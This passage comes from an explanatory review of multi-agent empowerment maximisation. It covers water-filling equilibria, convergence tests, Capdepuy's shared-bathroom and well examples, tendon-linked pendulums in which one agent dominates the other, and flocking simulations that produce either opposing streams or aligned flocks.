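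After the equilibrium determines the agents' scores, each selfish agent picks the action that leads to its own highest score at the next step. It predicts that step by assuming the others do nothing, even though the scoring calculation treats them as noisy. The program then applies all the agents' actions together and repeats the procedure from the resulting state.

A Gaussian distribution is the best reply to Gaussian noise, so agents that all use Gaussian distributions have no reason to switch to another shape. But *Asynchronous Iterative Waterfilling for Gaussian Frequency-Selective Interference Channels* (2008) notes that equilibria with other shapes may also exist, and water-filling wouldn't find those.

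### An example with two directions

Suppose agents A and B can each push in two independent directions. Each has a power budget of 10, sensor noise of variance 1 in both directions, and a gain of 1 for its own pushes. Half the power either agent uses in a direction leaks into the other's sensor in the same direction. If B uses power q in one direction, A's effective noise variance there is 1 + q/2.

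Let them begin with one direction each. Neither disturbs the other, and each has ½ log₂ 11 = 1.73 bits.

Now A water-fills. Its effective noise is 1 in its own direction and 1 + 10/2 = 6 in B's, so the water settles at (10 + 1 + 6)/2 = 8.5. A puts 7.5 units into its own direction and 2.5 into B's, which raises its empowerment to

½ log₂ 8.5 + ½ log₂(8.5/6) = 1.80 bits.

B's falls to 1.22 bits. B then water-fills in its turn, and the process continues:

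| Who has just moved | A's power in directions 1 and 2 | B's power in directions 1 and 2 | A's bits | B's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| A | 7.5, 2.5 | 0, 10 | 1.80 | 1.22 |
| B | 7.5, 2.5 | 3.75, 6.25 | 1.27 | 1.38 |
| A | 5.63, 4.38 | 3.75, 6.25 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| B | 5.63, 4.38 | 4.69, 5.31 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Limit | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Each move in the table gives the agent making it more bits, but both agents end with about a quarter fewer than they started with. At the even split, where neither agent can gain by moving alone, each direction has an effective noise of 3.5 and gives ½ log₂(1 + 5/3.5) = 0.64 bits.

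This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. A's payoffs are:

| | B keeps to its own direction | B water-fills |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to its own direction | 1.73 | 1.22 |
| A water-fills | 1.80 | 1.28 |

Communication engineers have studied the same game, with radio links or phone lines as the agents and frequency bands as the directions. Leshem and Zehavi (2009) show in their tutorial *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* that the type of game depends on the amount of leakage. At low leakage, water-filling is in both players' interest, so there is no dilemma. Above a first threshold, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Above a second, higher threshold, it resembles Chicken, in which each player prefers to give way if the other won't.

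With a budget ten times the noise, the thresholds fall at leakages of about 23% and 55%. The Chicken stage has its two lopsided equilibria only if the agents must choose between the two options in the table above. If the agent that gives way can redivide its budget freely, it does better by doing so, and the pair still move towards the even split as long as the leakage is below 100%.

| Leaked power | Even split (bits each) | One direction each (bits each) | Where selfish agents settle |
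|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.12 | 1.73 | Even split |
| 50% | 1.28 | 1.73 | Even split |
| 90% | 0.93 | 1.73 | Even split |
| 200% | 0.54 | 1.73 | Either, depending on how they adjust |

As long as the leakage is below 100%, selfish agents can't avoid the even split, which gets worse as the leakage grows. At 100% and above, keeping to separate directions is also an equilibrium, because interference makes the other agent's direction too noisy to be worth any of the budget. The even split remains an equilibrium too.

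### When do the rounds settle down?

In the example, each reply halves the distance to the even split because the leakage is one half. B starts 5 units away, A's reply is 2.5 units away, B's is 1.25, and so on.

Wang (2025), in *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control*, states the general principle. Let p and q be any two complete sets of power allocations, and let Φ turn each set into the agents' best replies to it. If there is a number β below 1 such that

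‖Φ(p) − Φ(q)‖ ≤ β ‖p − q‖

always holds, then Φ is a contraction. There is then exactly one equilibrium. The agents reach it from any starting point, and the distance left after t rounds is at most βᵗ times the original distance. They don't even need to update in an orderly way. Some can move more often than others, or work from old information, provided that nobody stops updating for good.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment* relies on Wang's conditions for convergence to a unique equilibrium. Wang suggests putting the strengths of interference in a matrix and checking that its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. But the matrix he gives, for agents with one direction each, always passes this check. Each entry is one agent's share of a total that also includes the sensor noise, so every row adds up to less than 1 however strong the interference is. This does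 no harm when each agent has one direction, because it has nothing to divide, but the matrix can't serve as a test when agents have several directions.

*The MIMO Iterative Waterfilling Algorithm* (Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa, 2008) gives a more useful test. For each push of size 1 by agent r, there is a smallest push by agent q that would have the same effect on q's sensor. The square of the largest of these q pushes measures r's interference with q. If these numbers add up to less than 1 for every agent, best replies form a contraction. The full condition also allows the agents to have different weights, and with two agents it requires only that the product of their two numbers is below 1. If every agent in a group of 125 interfered equally with all the others, each interference number would have to be below about 0.008.

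This version of the test assumes that an agent can move its sensor reading in every direction the reading can vary. Scutari and colleagues found that agents with more sensor dimensions than independent pushes need a stricter condition. Empowerment calculations over long horizons often don't need the stricter condition, because a long sequence of pushes usually affects only a few readings.

The simulations in *Multi-Agent Empowerment*, of linked pendulums and a flock, are even simpler. Each agent's sensor measures a single angle, so each agent has only one direction that matters, and no dilemma can arise about dividing power between directions. An agent's best probing distribution is the same whatever the others do, so the calculation settles after one round at any strength of interference.

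Selfish maximising can still be inefficient. With one direction, a budget of 10, noise of 1 and a leakage of one half, two neighbours that vary their pushes at the same time have 0.71 bits of empowerment each. If they took turns, each would average 0.86 bits. But using the whole budget is always the best reply, so neither would stop varying its pushes during the other's turn.

### When they never settle

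Both tests are sufficient but not necessary for convergence, so iterative water-filling can converge even when they fail. Leshem and Zehavi report that it converges in all typical cases for broadband phone lines, where it has been widely used, but they also construct small examples in which it doesn't.

In one example, three agents stand in a ring, and each interferes only with the next, at twice the power of the next agent's own signal. There are two bands, and the second is noisier than the first by one agent's power budget. Suppose the agents update in turn. The first chooses band 1, which drives the second to band 2 and leaves band 1 clear for the third. The third then interferes with the first, which moves to band 2, and the switching continues around the ring forever. If the agents all update at once, they jump back and forth between the bands together. The game has one equilibrium,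 in which each agent puts two thirds of its power in band 1, but neither method of updating reaches it.

The order of updating can also decide how well the agents do. In a variant of the example with two agents and two directions, the leaked power is twice the direct power and both agents start in direction 1. If A updates first, it switches to direction 2, B stays in direction 1, and each has 1.73 bits of empowerment from then on. If both update at once, they keep switching together between the two directions forever.

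Wang describes a standard way to stop such oscillations, in which each agent moves only part of the way towards its best reply each time. If both agents here move halfway, they arrive at the even split and stay there, with 0.54 bits each. This equilibrium gives them less than a third of the empowerment they would have had by moving one after the other. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* updates its agents one at a time, which works better in this case. When there is more than one equilibrium, though, an agent's calculated empowerment can depend on which agent updates first.

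### Getting out of a bad equilibrium

The price of anarchy is the loss that agents suffer because each acts for itself. In the two-direction example with half the power leaking, each agent would get 35% more by cooperating than by competing. Engineers want to recover such losses, and Leshem and Zehavi review several ways to do it.

One remedy is bargaining. John Nash proposed that two parties should start from what each would get without an agreement, then choose the feasible outcome that maximises the product of their gains over it. In the example, the starting point is 1.28 bits each. If the agents bargain over who gets which direction, the solution is one direction each, and both gain 0.45 bits. *Bargaining over the interference channel* reports simulations in which the cooperative solution was significantly better than the competitive equilibrium. But this remedy assumes that the parties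 will keep to the agreement, and selfish maximisers might not, because an agent can get 1.80 bits by breaking it.

Another remedy changes the payoffs so that nobody wants to defect. In a scheme called band preference, a regulator assigns each user a weight for each band, and users water-fill to maximise their weighted total. Suppose each agent's bits in the other's direction count for only a fraction w of their normal value. When the agents keep to their own directions, the value of A's last unit of power is proportional to 1/11 where it is and w/6 in B's direction, so A stays put if w is at most 6/11. Iterative water-filling then leads the agents to separate directions, even if they start from the even split. The agents are still selfish, but they are no longer maximising empowerment, and someone has to decide which direction belongs to whom.

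In a third approach, each user aims to reach a target rate with as little power as possible. In the example, two agents that each wanted 1 bit would use 4 units of power each instead of 10, so they would disturb each other less. They would still spread their power over both directions, although 3 units each would be enough if each used a different direction. An empowerment maximiser has no such target, because more bits are always better for it.

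All these figures assume that each agent treats the other's actions as noise. A receiver that can decode the other signal can subtract it, and Leshem and Zehavi recall a classic result that very strong interference therefore doesn't reduce the users' data rates. With a budget of 10 and noise of 1, interference is that strong only if the leaked power is at least 11 times the direct power. An agent that could recognise what its neighbour was doing might recover some of its lost influence in the same way, without an agreement or a regulator. The water-filling calculation ignores this possibility, so its scores can be too low for such an agent.

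## When do two selfish agents help, avoid or dominate each other?

In an example from Capdepuy's thesis, two agents share a bathroom that has room for only one of them. They take turns, each can stay where it is or go in or out, and both can see who is inside. An agent has 1 bit of empowerment when the bathroom is empty, because it can go in or stay out, and also when it is inside, because it can stay or leave. When the other agent is inside, the one outside can only wait, so it has 0 bits.

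If both agents stay outside, each has 1 bit of empowerment. But a selfish agent does better to go in and stay there, because nothing the other agent does can then lower its empowerment. If A waits outside and B goes in half the time, A's expected empowerment at its next turn is only 0.5 bits.

If the bathroom is replaced with a well, an agent can enter but can't leave without the other's help. Capdepuy classes this situation as collaborative, because an agent in the well has no empowerment and both are best off outside. Yet if B is already in the well, A gains no empowerment by pulling it out. A has 1 bit either way, because it can choose whether to rescue B while B is in the well, and whether to enter the well itself once B is out.

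A longer horizon makes things worse for B. In two steps, A can leave B in the well, pull B out, or pull B out and then go in itself. These three outcomes give A an empowerment of 1.58 bits. If the well starts empty and B keeps out of it, A can reach only two outcomes, which give it 1 bit. A maximiser with a two-step horizon therefore leaves B in the well, because being able to pull B out gives A an extra possible outcome.

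In Capdepuy's competitive environment with two states, described in the last section, selfishness leaves both agents with less empowerment than they could have. Each has about 0.06 bits at equilibrium, although each could have had about 0.15. When the state favours A, one of B's actions lets A set the chance of keeping that state to either 20% or 80%, while B's other action narrows A's choice to 30% or 70%. The wider range would give A more empowerment, but A always picks the higher chance, so B chooses the narrower range to avoid prolonging a state that is bad for B. When the state favours B, A limits B's choice for the same reason.

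### Two agents that collide

Some early evidence suggested that selfish agents could benefit from getting in each other's way. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv asked when two agents both gain empowerment from interacting, and measured how much they gain.

The researchers put two L-shaped agents on an 8-by-8 grid whose opposite edges join up. At each step, both agents could move one square vertically or horizontally, but a move failed if it would make them overlap. The researchers varied the size of the L, which determined how often the agents blocked each other. At size zero, the agents could pass through each other.

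Each agent had a sensor that reported the agent's own position, which takes 6 bits, and between 0 and 6 bits of the other agent's position. Each bit had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, so it was wrong 10% of the time. When the sensor reported all 12 bits, the whole reading was correct 28% of the time.

Empowerment rose only when the agents both constrained each other and had information about each other. Neither condition alone made a difference. Once the agents could collide, each additional bit of information about the other's position helped. Larger bodies also helped, until the agents collided so often that they could hardly move. Agents whose L was longer in one direction than the other did significantly better than symmetrical ones.

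However, the highest empowerment values were below 0.02 bits, while an agent with four moves could in principle have 2 bits. The agents also didn't use empowerment to choose their moves. The researchers calculated it by trying every move from every starting position, so the experiment doesn't show that selfish agents would seek each other out. Capdepuy and colleagues nevertheless concluded that empowerment would be a natural drive towards collective behaviour.

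The calculation was also "blind", meaning that it used one distribution over actions for all starting positions, as if the agent didn't know where it was. Capdepuy's thesis shows how much this matters, using a ring of six tiles. Agent A occupies one tile and can go left, go right or stay. Agent B occupies a block of tiles and never moves. All starting positions are equally likely, and A sees both positions after its move.

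If A doesn't know where it started and there is no B, every action leaves it equally likely to be on any tile, so it has zero empowerment. With B in the way, going left makes A more likely to end up with B immediately on its left, and going right does the opposite. If B leaves m tiles free, and m is between 2 and 5, this gives A exactly 2/m bits. If A knows the starting positions, B only takes options away:

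| Tiles B occupies | A's bits if it doesn't know the start | A's bits if it knows the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

B helps only as a landmark, so a fixed post would work just as well. Over eight steps, a lost agent can walk left four times, which guarantees that it reaches a one-tile B, and then walk back to any of the five free tiles. This gives it log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of empowerment, whereas without B it would have none, even over eight steps.

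The ring also shows why the agents needed information about each other. For a lost agent, the effect of an action shows up only in A's position relative to B, much as you can tell how one switch affects a hall light only if you know the position of the other switch. A sensor that covers both positions therefore gives the agent some information about the effect of its action, even if 90% of the readings are random, while a perfect reading of A's position alone gives it none.

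The 2007 result shows that a disoriented agent can use a neighbour to work out its position. An agent that already knows where everything is, as most simulated maximisers do, has more empowerment on this ring when no other agent is in its way. I would therefore not treat the result as evidence that selfish agents generally benefit from having other agents around.

### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

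The clearest case of dominance comes from agents that act on their empowerment scores. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes two pendulums whose tips are linked by an elastic tendon. Each agent applies torque only at its own hinge and senses only its own angle. The scores are calculated by iterative water-filling over a horizon of 1.3 seconds (130 time steps), and each agent then applies the torque that raises its own score the most.

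The researchers varied the maximum torque of each agent and recorded which pendulums ended up standing:

| Torque limits | Outcome when both agents are selfish |
|---|---|
| One agent much stronger | The stronger one tends to stand, and holds the weaker one down through the tendon |
| Similar strength | Both can stand |
| Less than about 0.5 | Neither agent stands |

A pendulum counted as standing if it was within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical, which is a generous test. According to the project page, similar strength can also leave both pendulums down.

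Holding a pendulum upright raises empowerment because small pushes have larger effects when it is about to topple. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) explains that a pendulum with a weak motor can reach fewer states in a controlled way from the bottom than from the top.

The difference grows quickly with the horizon. For the metre-long pendulum described earlier, it was a little over twofold at half a second. In the linear approximation, a kick of 0.1 radians per second changes the angle after 1.3 seconds by 0.94 radians at the top and 0.026 at the bottom, a difference of about 37-fold.

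When both pendulums stand, both agents have high empowerment, but generally less than an agent that dominates. Interference offers a likely explanation. Imagine that a rigid bar replaced the tendon, so that both agents pushed on the same angle. For two agents with equal power budgets P, each would have

½ log₂(1 + P/(N + P)),

which is less than half a bit however large P is. Each agent's pushes would have to compete with equally large pushes from the other.

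If one agent could push three times as hard as the other, its power budget would be nine times as large. The stronger agent's empowerment could approach ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits, while the weaker agent's could never exceed ½ log₂(1 + 1/9) = 0.08 bits. An elastic tendon transmits less of each push than a bar would, so the real figures would be less extreme.

The neighbour's position matters as well as its strength. An upright neighbour is unstable, so its small pushes grow into large movements that pull on the tendon. A neighbour near the bottom moves much less when it pushes, so it adds less noise. A dominant agent therefore benefits from having its neighbour down. Its objective doesn't mention the neighbour, and it holds the neighbour down only because the tendon connects them.

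The paper calls it cooperative when both pendulums stand upright, but neither agent gives anything up for the other. Each pushes itself upright, and neither is strong enough to stop the other. The experiment compares selfish agents with altruistic ones, which do change the outcome, but it doesn't test pendulums without a tendon. It therefore can't show whether two equal agents help each other stand or are just unable to stop each other.

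### Keeping away from an unpredictable neighbour

The pendulums can't move away from each other, but the agents in Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013) are discs on an open plane, so a maximiser can choose whether to risk a collision.

Each disc has a radius of 15 centimetres. At every step it turns by up to 45 degrees and then accelerates in its new direction. Discs that collide bounce apart. The maximiser starts out heading north-east, and the other disc heads south-west from a fixed starting point. The researchers tried three versions of the other disc:

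- The unpredictable disc turns at random at each step.
- The predictable disc moves in a straight line, and the maximiser's model includes this.
- The immovable disc stays where it is.

To score a position, the program took five possible turns at each of four steps and simulated each of the resulting 625 sequences ten times. The sensor recorded the maximiser's final position and velocity. From these 6,250 samples, the program worked out how the readings varied with the turns, treated the variation that the turns didn't explain as Gaussian noise, and calculated the capacity by water-filling. This version of the method measures noise separately for each state, whereas earlier versions assumed the same amount everywhere. A place near an erratic neighbour can therefore score lower than an empty one.

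The score was constant wherever the discs could not meet. It dropped substantially where a collision with the unpredictable disc was possible but not certain, because the same sequence of turns could end in a collision on one run and a near miss on the next. The predictable disc lowered the score much less, and the immovable one only slightly, because these two could block the maximiser's path but didn't make the results of its actions uncertain.

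Some collisions even raised the score. If the discs started overlapping, the simulated bounce pushed them apart and gave the maximiser extra speed, which let it reach more places. It could use this speed better when it knew what the other disc would do.

Salge and colleagues then let the maximiser move. At each step it tried five turns and took the one that led to the highest score. Only three of its plotted paths hit the unpredictable disc, while most of those near the predictable disc ended in a collision, so the maximiser was avoiding uncertainty rather than contact. Collisions do no damage in this world. If they broke the agent's motors, it would have a reason to avoid every kind of disc.

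This seems to contradict the 2007 experiment, where agents gained from being able to collide, but the agents in the two cases know different things. The maximiser on the plane calculates its score from a known starting position, so it doesn't need a landmark. Apart from the boost from a bounce, a neighbour can therefore only add noise or get in its way.

The experiment tests only one side of an encounter, because the other disc isn't maximising anything. Two maximisers might have less reason to avoid each other, because the usual greedy rule always picks the same action in the same situation, apart from ties. A maximiser with a perfect model of its neighbour could therefore predict the neighbour exactly. But that model would have to include the neighbour's model of the maximiser, and so on. The studies of two maximisers avoid this regress by making simpler assumptions.

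### What an agent assumes about its neighbour

Suppose B flips the hall switch one time in ten. A's empowerment over the light depends on what A assumes about B:

| A's assumption about B | A's empowerment |
|---|---|
| B is frozen | 1 bit |
| B acts at random, choosing each action equally often | 0 bits |
| B follows its probing distribution, which flips half the time | 0 bits |
| B behaves as observed | 0.53 bits |

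The same hall can therefore look like a place of complete control or of none, although nothing about B's behaviour has changed.

Assuming that the neighbour is frozen removes interference, which helps isolate other effects, as on the ring of six tiles. The assumption can also remove a conflict, as in the bathroom example. An agent that expects its neighbour to stay put has 1 bit of empowerment whether it is inside or the bathroom is empty, so it has no reason to occupy the bathroom.

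An agent can assume its neighbour acts at random without knowing the neighbour's habits. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, made this assumption for a computer-controlled opponent in a dungeon game. The opponent acts to lower the player's empowerment as well as to raise its own, so it isn't purely selfish. The two take turns, so the opponent has to predict the player's reply before it can score its own next position, and it treats all the player's actions as equally likely. But the player is heading for a goal square, not moving at random. The opponent will therefore underestimate how often the player makes a good move.

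Using a neighbour's observed behaviour gives the most accurate empowerment score if that behaviour is stable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a human's empowerment this way, by averaging over a robot's policy. But the policy must be known and fixed during the calculation. If agents A and B each base their score on the other's current policy, both may change their behaviour when they act on the results, which would make both scores out of date.

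A probing distribution removes the need to know how the neighbour really behaves, but it may be nothing like that behaviour. A pendulum balanced at the top needs only very small torques, yet its neighbour's score includes noise from every torque the pendulum might apply within its power budget. By contrast, the maximiser on the plane would have treated a disc as harmless if its model had predicted that the disc would move in a straight line.

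*Multi-Agent Empowerment* combines two of these assumptions. Each pendulum agent calculates its score as if the other were following its probing distribution, then chooses its torque as if the other's torque were zero. The Nash equilibrium applies only to the probing distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that either agent's torque is the best response to what the other actually does.

The difference matters most when one agent is holding the other down. Even when the stronger agent is pulling hard through the tendon, the weaker one chooses each torque as if that pull would stop. It recalculates from the new state every 0.01 seconds, but makes the same assumption each time. The error in any one step is small, yet the weaker agent can't plan around a sustained pull, for example by timing its swings for moments when the other pulls less.

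The linear approximation has a similar limitation because it starts from the motion the pendulums would have if neither agent applied torque for 1.3 seconds. A standing pendulum that needs constant torque to resist the tendon would fall in that time. The simulation also tests only this rule on two linked pendulums, and agents that anticipated each other's torques might settle into dominance at different strengths, or not at all.

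### Neighbours that could learn

The agents in these studies don't learn about each other. The frozen neighbour on the ring and the discs on the plane follow fixed rules, and the pendulum agents already have an exact model of the physics and start each calculation from scratch. The evidence also comes from only some small grids, two discs and one pair of pendulums. Tiomkin and colleagues, whose single-agent method the pendulum study extends, had called the question of when selfish agents cooperate or conflict a promising area for future research.

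Learning could change an agent's response to an unpredictable neighbour. Salge and colleagues speculate that an agent with a short horizon would keep its distance, while one with a longer horizon might gain by spending time with the neighbour until it could predict the neighbour better. They give the example of a crowded shopping street, where someone who can tell which way other people will step can pass closer to them without bumping into them. Spending time with the neighbour would help only if its behaviour had a pattern to learn. The greedy agent in their experiment can't plan to learn in this way, because it doesn't expect its model to improve.

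Maximising their own empowerment could also lead agents to arrangements that suit both sides. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* argues that other agents usually make an environment noisier and compete for the things worth controlling, but that a predictable or submissive neighbour leaves an agent's empowerment high. It also suggests that two agents might divide the available toys between them without any explicit agreement. These are arguments, not experimental results. A submissive neighbour may have lost most of its own empowerment, like the pendulum held down by the tendon.

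## What patterns form when many agents maximise their own empowerment?

Simulations of crowds in which each agent maximises its own empowerment have produced clusters, opposing streams, tight flocks and smoother traffic, depending on what the agents sense and how they affect each other. An agent that knows where everything is usually does better when its only neighbour is out of the way. In a crowd, no agent can keep clear of everyone, and the other agents may be all there is to sense.

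### Neighbours to sense and room to move

In the 2007 paper that put two L-shaped agents on a grid, Capdepuy and colleagues also placed between 1 and nearly 100 agents on a bigger grid. Each agent took up one tile and couldn't enter an occupied one. Each had a four-part sensor that measured how crowded the tiles around it were, with a range of one, two or three tiles. The agents moved at random, and the researchers calculated their empowerment over a single step.

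For all three sensors, empowerment was lowest when the grid was nearly empty or nearly full, and highest in between. An agent that senses only its neighbours can't detect the effect of its moves when it has no neighbours, and it can't move when the grid is full.

A row of tiles shows how the two limits combine. Suppose each tile holds an agent with probability ρ, and one agent tries to step left or right while the others stay still. Its sensor then detects whether the tiles on either side of it are occupied. After trying to go left, the agent has either an empty tile on its right (the one it just left) or a neighbour on its left (the one that blocked it). A reading of "left empty, right occupied" therefore means it tried to go right, and by symmetry the opposite reading means it tried to go left. If both sides read the same, the reading carries no information about the action. The reading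 identifies the action with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), which is also the capacity in bits. The capacity is zero when the row is empty or full, 0.18 bits when 10% or 90% of the tiles are occupied, and 0.5 bits when half are.

This is blind empowerment, as in the experiment with two agents. If the agent knows beforehand which neighbouring tiles are free, its average capacity becomes ρ(1 − ρ)(3 − ρ), which peaks at 0.63 bits when about 45% of the tiles are full. Capdepuy and colleagues found a similar shift on their grid when agents took account of their current sensor reading. The best density then depended on the sensor's range, whereas for blind empowerment it was the same with every sensor. They speculate that this resembles a biological niche, since each kind of sensor works best in its own range of conditions.

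### A thousand agents on a grid

Chen and Prokopenko (2025) explain in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* that blind empowerment can't guide an agent's choices, because the agent has to distinguish between states before it can prefer one. In the third experiment in the 2007 paper, each possible sensor reading therefore had its own score, and the agents acted on the scores.

Capdepuy and colleagues scattered 1,000 agents over a grid of 100 by 100 tiles whose opposite edges join up. An agent's sensor counted the agents in the 7-by-7 square around it. The simulation ran in epochs of a million moves:

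1. In the first epoch, the agents moved at random while the program recorded how each action changed the count.
2. At the end of each epoch, the program used all the records so far to calculate the empowerment of each count.
3. In the next epoch, each agent tried out its possible moves virtually and took the one that led to the highest-scoring count. It broke ties at random.

The agents' behaviour and the statistics thus changed each other. In one run, scores rose steeply between about epochs 65 and 130, as dense clusters formed with a ring of agents around each. The clusters then slowly dissolved. Around epoch 700, a large cluster became much denser and later developed regularly spaced holes and horizontal lines. In other cases, the world split into stable areas of different density, or clusters pulsed between high and low density. Similar structures appeared in many runs, but the highly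 organised ones all eventually gave way to a new rule and a new pattern.

The scoring rule partly explains this. With a tenth of the tiles occupied, a 7-by-7 square holds about five agents on average. If the current scores favour a count of 20, agents can only reach it by crowding together, which empties the rest of the grid. Capdepuy and colleagues suggest that a structure can then reinforce the behaviour that produced it.

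Agents that each maximised their own empowerment organised themselves into patterns, but gained little control from them. In the plotted run, average empowerment stayed below 0.007 bits, out of a possible 2. One reason is that a count carries no information about direction. Stepping right raises the count at the left edge of a cluster and lowers it at the right edge, and the program pooled both cases, so steps left and right looked alike. Only lopsided structures such as stripes would make some directions distinguishable from others, which may be why scores were rising slowly when the horizontal lines appeared. The greedy rule takes the highest score however small the margin, so differences of thousandths of a bit were enough to move a thousand agents around.

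### A flock that splits in two

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* applies the water-filling method to a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed in a flat world whose edges join up. It builds on a 1995 model by Tamás Vicsek and colleagues, in which each agent turns towards the average heading of its neighbours. In the new version, each agent can also control its own angular acceleration, and its sensor measures only its own heading.

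The usual measure of agreement in a flock is the order parameter,

φ = |(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)/N|,

where each v is an arrow of length 1 pointing the way one agent is heading. If all the agents head the same way, φ is 1. If their headings cancel out, it is 0.

With the alignment rule alone, the order parameter φ quickly approached 1 and the agents' average empowerment fell steadily. When every agent also acted to raise its own empowerment, φ stayed near 0 and average empowerment stayed much higher. Starting from random headings, the agents still organised themselves, first into thin filaments and then into a single band that wrapped around the world, with two streams moving in opposite directions. Equal and opposite streams cancel, so φ is near 0 for this pattern, as it is for random headings.

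An agent aligned with its neighbours has less control over its heading because the alignment rule undoes its turns. In a simplified version of the rule, the neighbours turn the agent towards their own heading at a rate of k sin Δ, where Δ is the angle between the two headings. If the agent is aligned with them and nudges itself by 1 degree, the deviation shrinks to 0.14 degrees after a time of 2/k. If it is heading directly against them, the same nudge grows to 7.4 degrees in that time. With sensor noise as large as a typical nudge, the aligned agent has 0.013 bits of empowerment, the opposed one has 2.90 bits, and an agent with no neighbours has 0.5 bits. The flock's heading corresponds to the bottom position of the pendulum, and the opposite heading to the top. Alignment also passes the neighbours' nudges on to the agent, which adds noise.

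Every agent would therefore gain by opposing all its neighbours, but they can't all do so, because if A opposes B and C opposes A, then C agrees with B. In a version of the flock where everyone else acts to empower a single leader, the leader moves against an aligned crowd. When all the agents are selfish, the best they can do on average is make their neighbours' pulls cancel. This explains the low order parameter but not the two streams, since headings spread evenly around the circle would cancel just as well. Which pattern forms presumably depends on which agents meet as they move, but the paper doesn't derive this.

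Calculating interference for such a flock is feasible because one agent's influence on another falls off very quickly with distance. The researchers measured it for all pairs in three random states:

| Distance between the agents | Average strength of influence | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.76 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10% |
| 1.76 to 3.52 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 30% |
| 3.52 to 5.28 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 46% |
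| Over 5.28 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 15% |

Noise grows with the square of influence, so on these averages an agent in the second row adds about 1/500,000 as much noise as one in the first. A program that kept only the nearest group would calculate about 1,500 disturbances per round (about 12 per agent) instead of 15,500. The number per agent would stay the same in a larger flock of the same density.

### A flock that stays together

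An earlier study, *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (2019), found the opposite pattern with a very similar objective. Charlesworth and Turner simulated agents that keep as many different views as possible within reach, a principle they call future state maximisation.

The agents, typically 50, are discs of radius 1 on an infinite plane. At each step, an agent can move straight ahead by 8, 10 or 12 units, or turn 15 degrees left or right and move 10. It sees the others through a ring of 40 sensors, each covering 9 degrees and reading 1 if other discs fill more than half of it, and 0 otherwise. To choose a move, the agent looks four steps ahead. Each of its five moves leads to a tree of 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 possible future states, and the agent works out what it would see in each, assuming the others keep moving in a straight line. It chooses the move whose tree contains the most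 distinct views.

This is close to empowerment in a world without noise. The logarithm of the count is the empowerment of an agent that could stop after any step in the tree and observe the result. The main difference is that neighbours moving in straight lines are perfectly predictable, so they never add uncertainty about the effects of the agent's actions.

The agents formed a tight flock with an order parameter of about 0.98, within 1% of a typical value for starlings. They collided 100 to 1,000 times less often than in a control, although nothing in the simulation pushed them apart. An imagined collision ended that branch of the tree, so the agent lost all the views beyond it.

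The agents all move the same way because each maximises the number of different views it could have later, not the variety in the flock now. An agent has the most ways to rearrange its view when nearby agents are moving in the same direction. A lone disc can fill half a sensor only within about 25 units. Two agents with the same heading and speed stay in range indefinitely, while two heading in opposite directions separate by 20 units a step and soon lose sight of each other. An agent far from the flock sees it as a small patch, which it can shift around its ring of sensors by turning but can't otherwise change much. It can reach only nine headings in four steps, so it has about nine possible views. If the flock is too far away to register at all, all the agent's possible futures give it the same view.

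The result depends on the agents' sensors, horizon and starting arrangement. Agents with too few sensors can't tell different views apart, but if they have too many, every view is unique and all moves score alike. With 50 agents and a horizon shorter than four steps, agents increasingly drifted away from the flock. Agents that started far apart or in disarray split into smaller groups because they couldn't find the aligned state within their horizon.

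Charlesworth and Turner trained a neural network on 10 million of the agents' decisions, and it reproduced the flock from only the agent's speed and its current and previous views. So a simple rule of thumb could in principle give an animal the same behaviour. Charlesworth and Turner don't suggest that birds search trees of this kind.

They also point out that agents' deviations from the flock's average motion were correlated over distances that grew with the size of the flock. Starling flocks share this property, which physicists associate with systems at a critical point between order and disorder. Chen and Prokopenko caution that empowerment and similar objectives sometimes lead to critical behaviour but don't guarantee it, and that these objectives don't account for the energy needed to stay organised.

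### How far does the sensor explain the difference?

*Multi-Agent Empowerment* points to the choice of sensor to explain why one flock splits and the other aligns. Agents in the split flock sense their own heading, which is harder to control when they all head the same way. In the aligned flock, agents instead sense where the others are, and heading the same way keeps the others in view.

Whether a flock forms depends on what the agents sense. If Charlesworth and Turner's agents sensed only their own heading, each could reach the same nine headings from any state where no collision threatened. Those states would all score the same, so no flock would form.

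The sensor alone can't explain the opposing streams, which also need the built-in alignment rule. Without that rule, the others would have no effect on an agent's heading, so every heading would be equally easy to control and the agent would have no reason to avoid matching theirs. Charlesworth and Turner's world has no such rule. An agent there can turn just as easily whichever way its neighbours are going, so moving in the same direction doesn't reduce its control over its heading.

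The pattern also depends on the agents' speed and turning angle. In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), Turner kept the visual sensor and replaced the count of distinct views with their entropy, which also accounts for how often each view occurs in the tree. Relatively fast agents with moderate turning commonly formed aligned flocks. With other speeds and turning angles, the same objective and kind of sensor produced disordered groups or rotating clusters.

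Agents' assumptions about their neighbours also affect the flock. Turner had agents model the others as making random turns at each step instead of flying straight. Assuming small turns of 5 to 7 degrees roughly halved the remaining disorder in the flock's alignment, probably because these turns matched how much the agents really varied. Once the assumed turns reached about 45 degrees, the flock lost its common heading. The agents in the split flock also treat their neighbours as noisy when they score a state, which could explain part of the contrast. Nobody has yet tested this directly by running the two sensors in the same world with the same assumptions.

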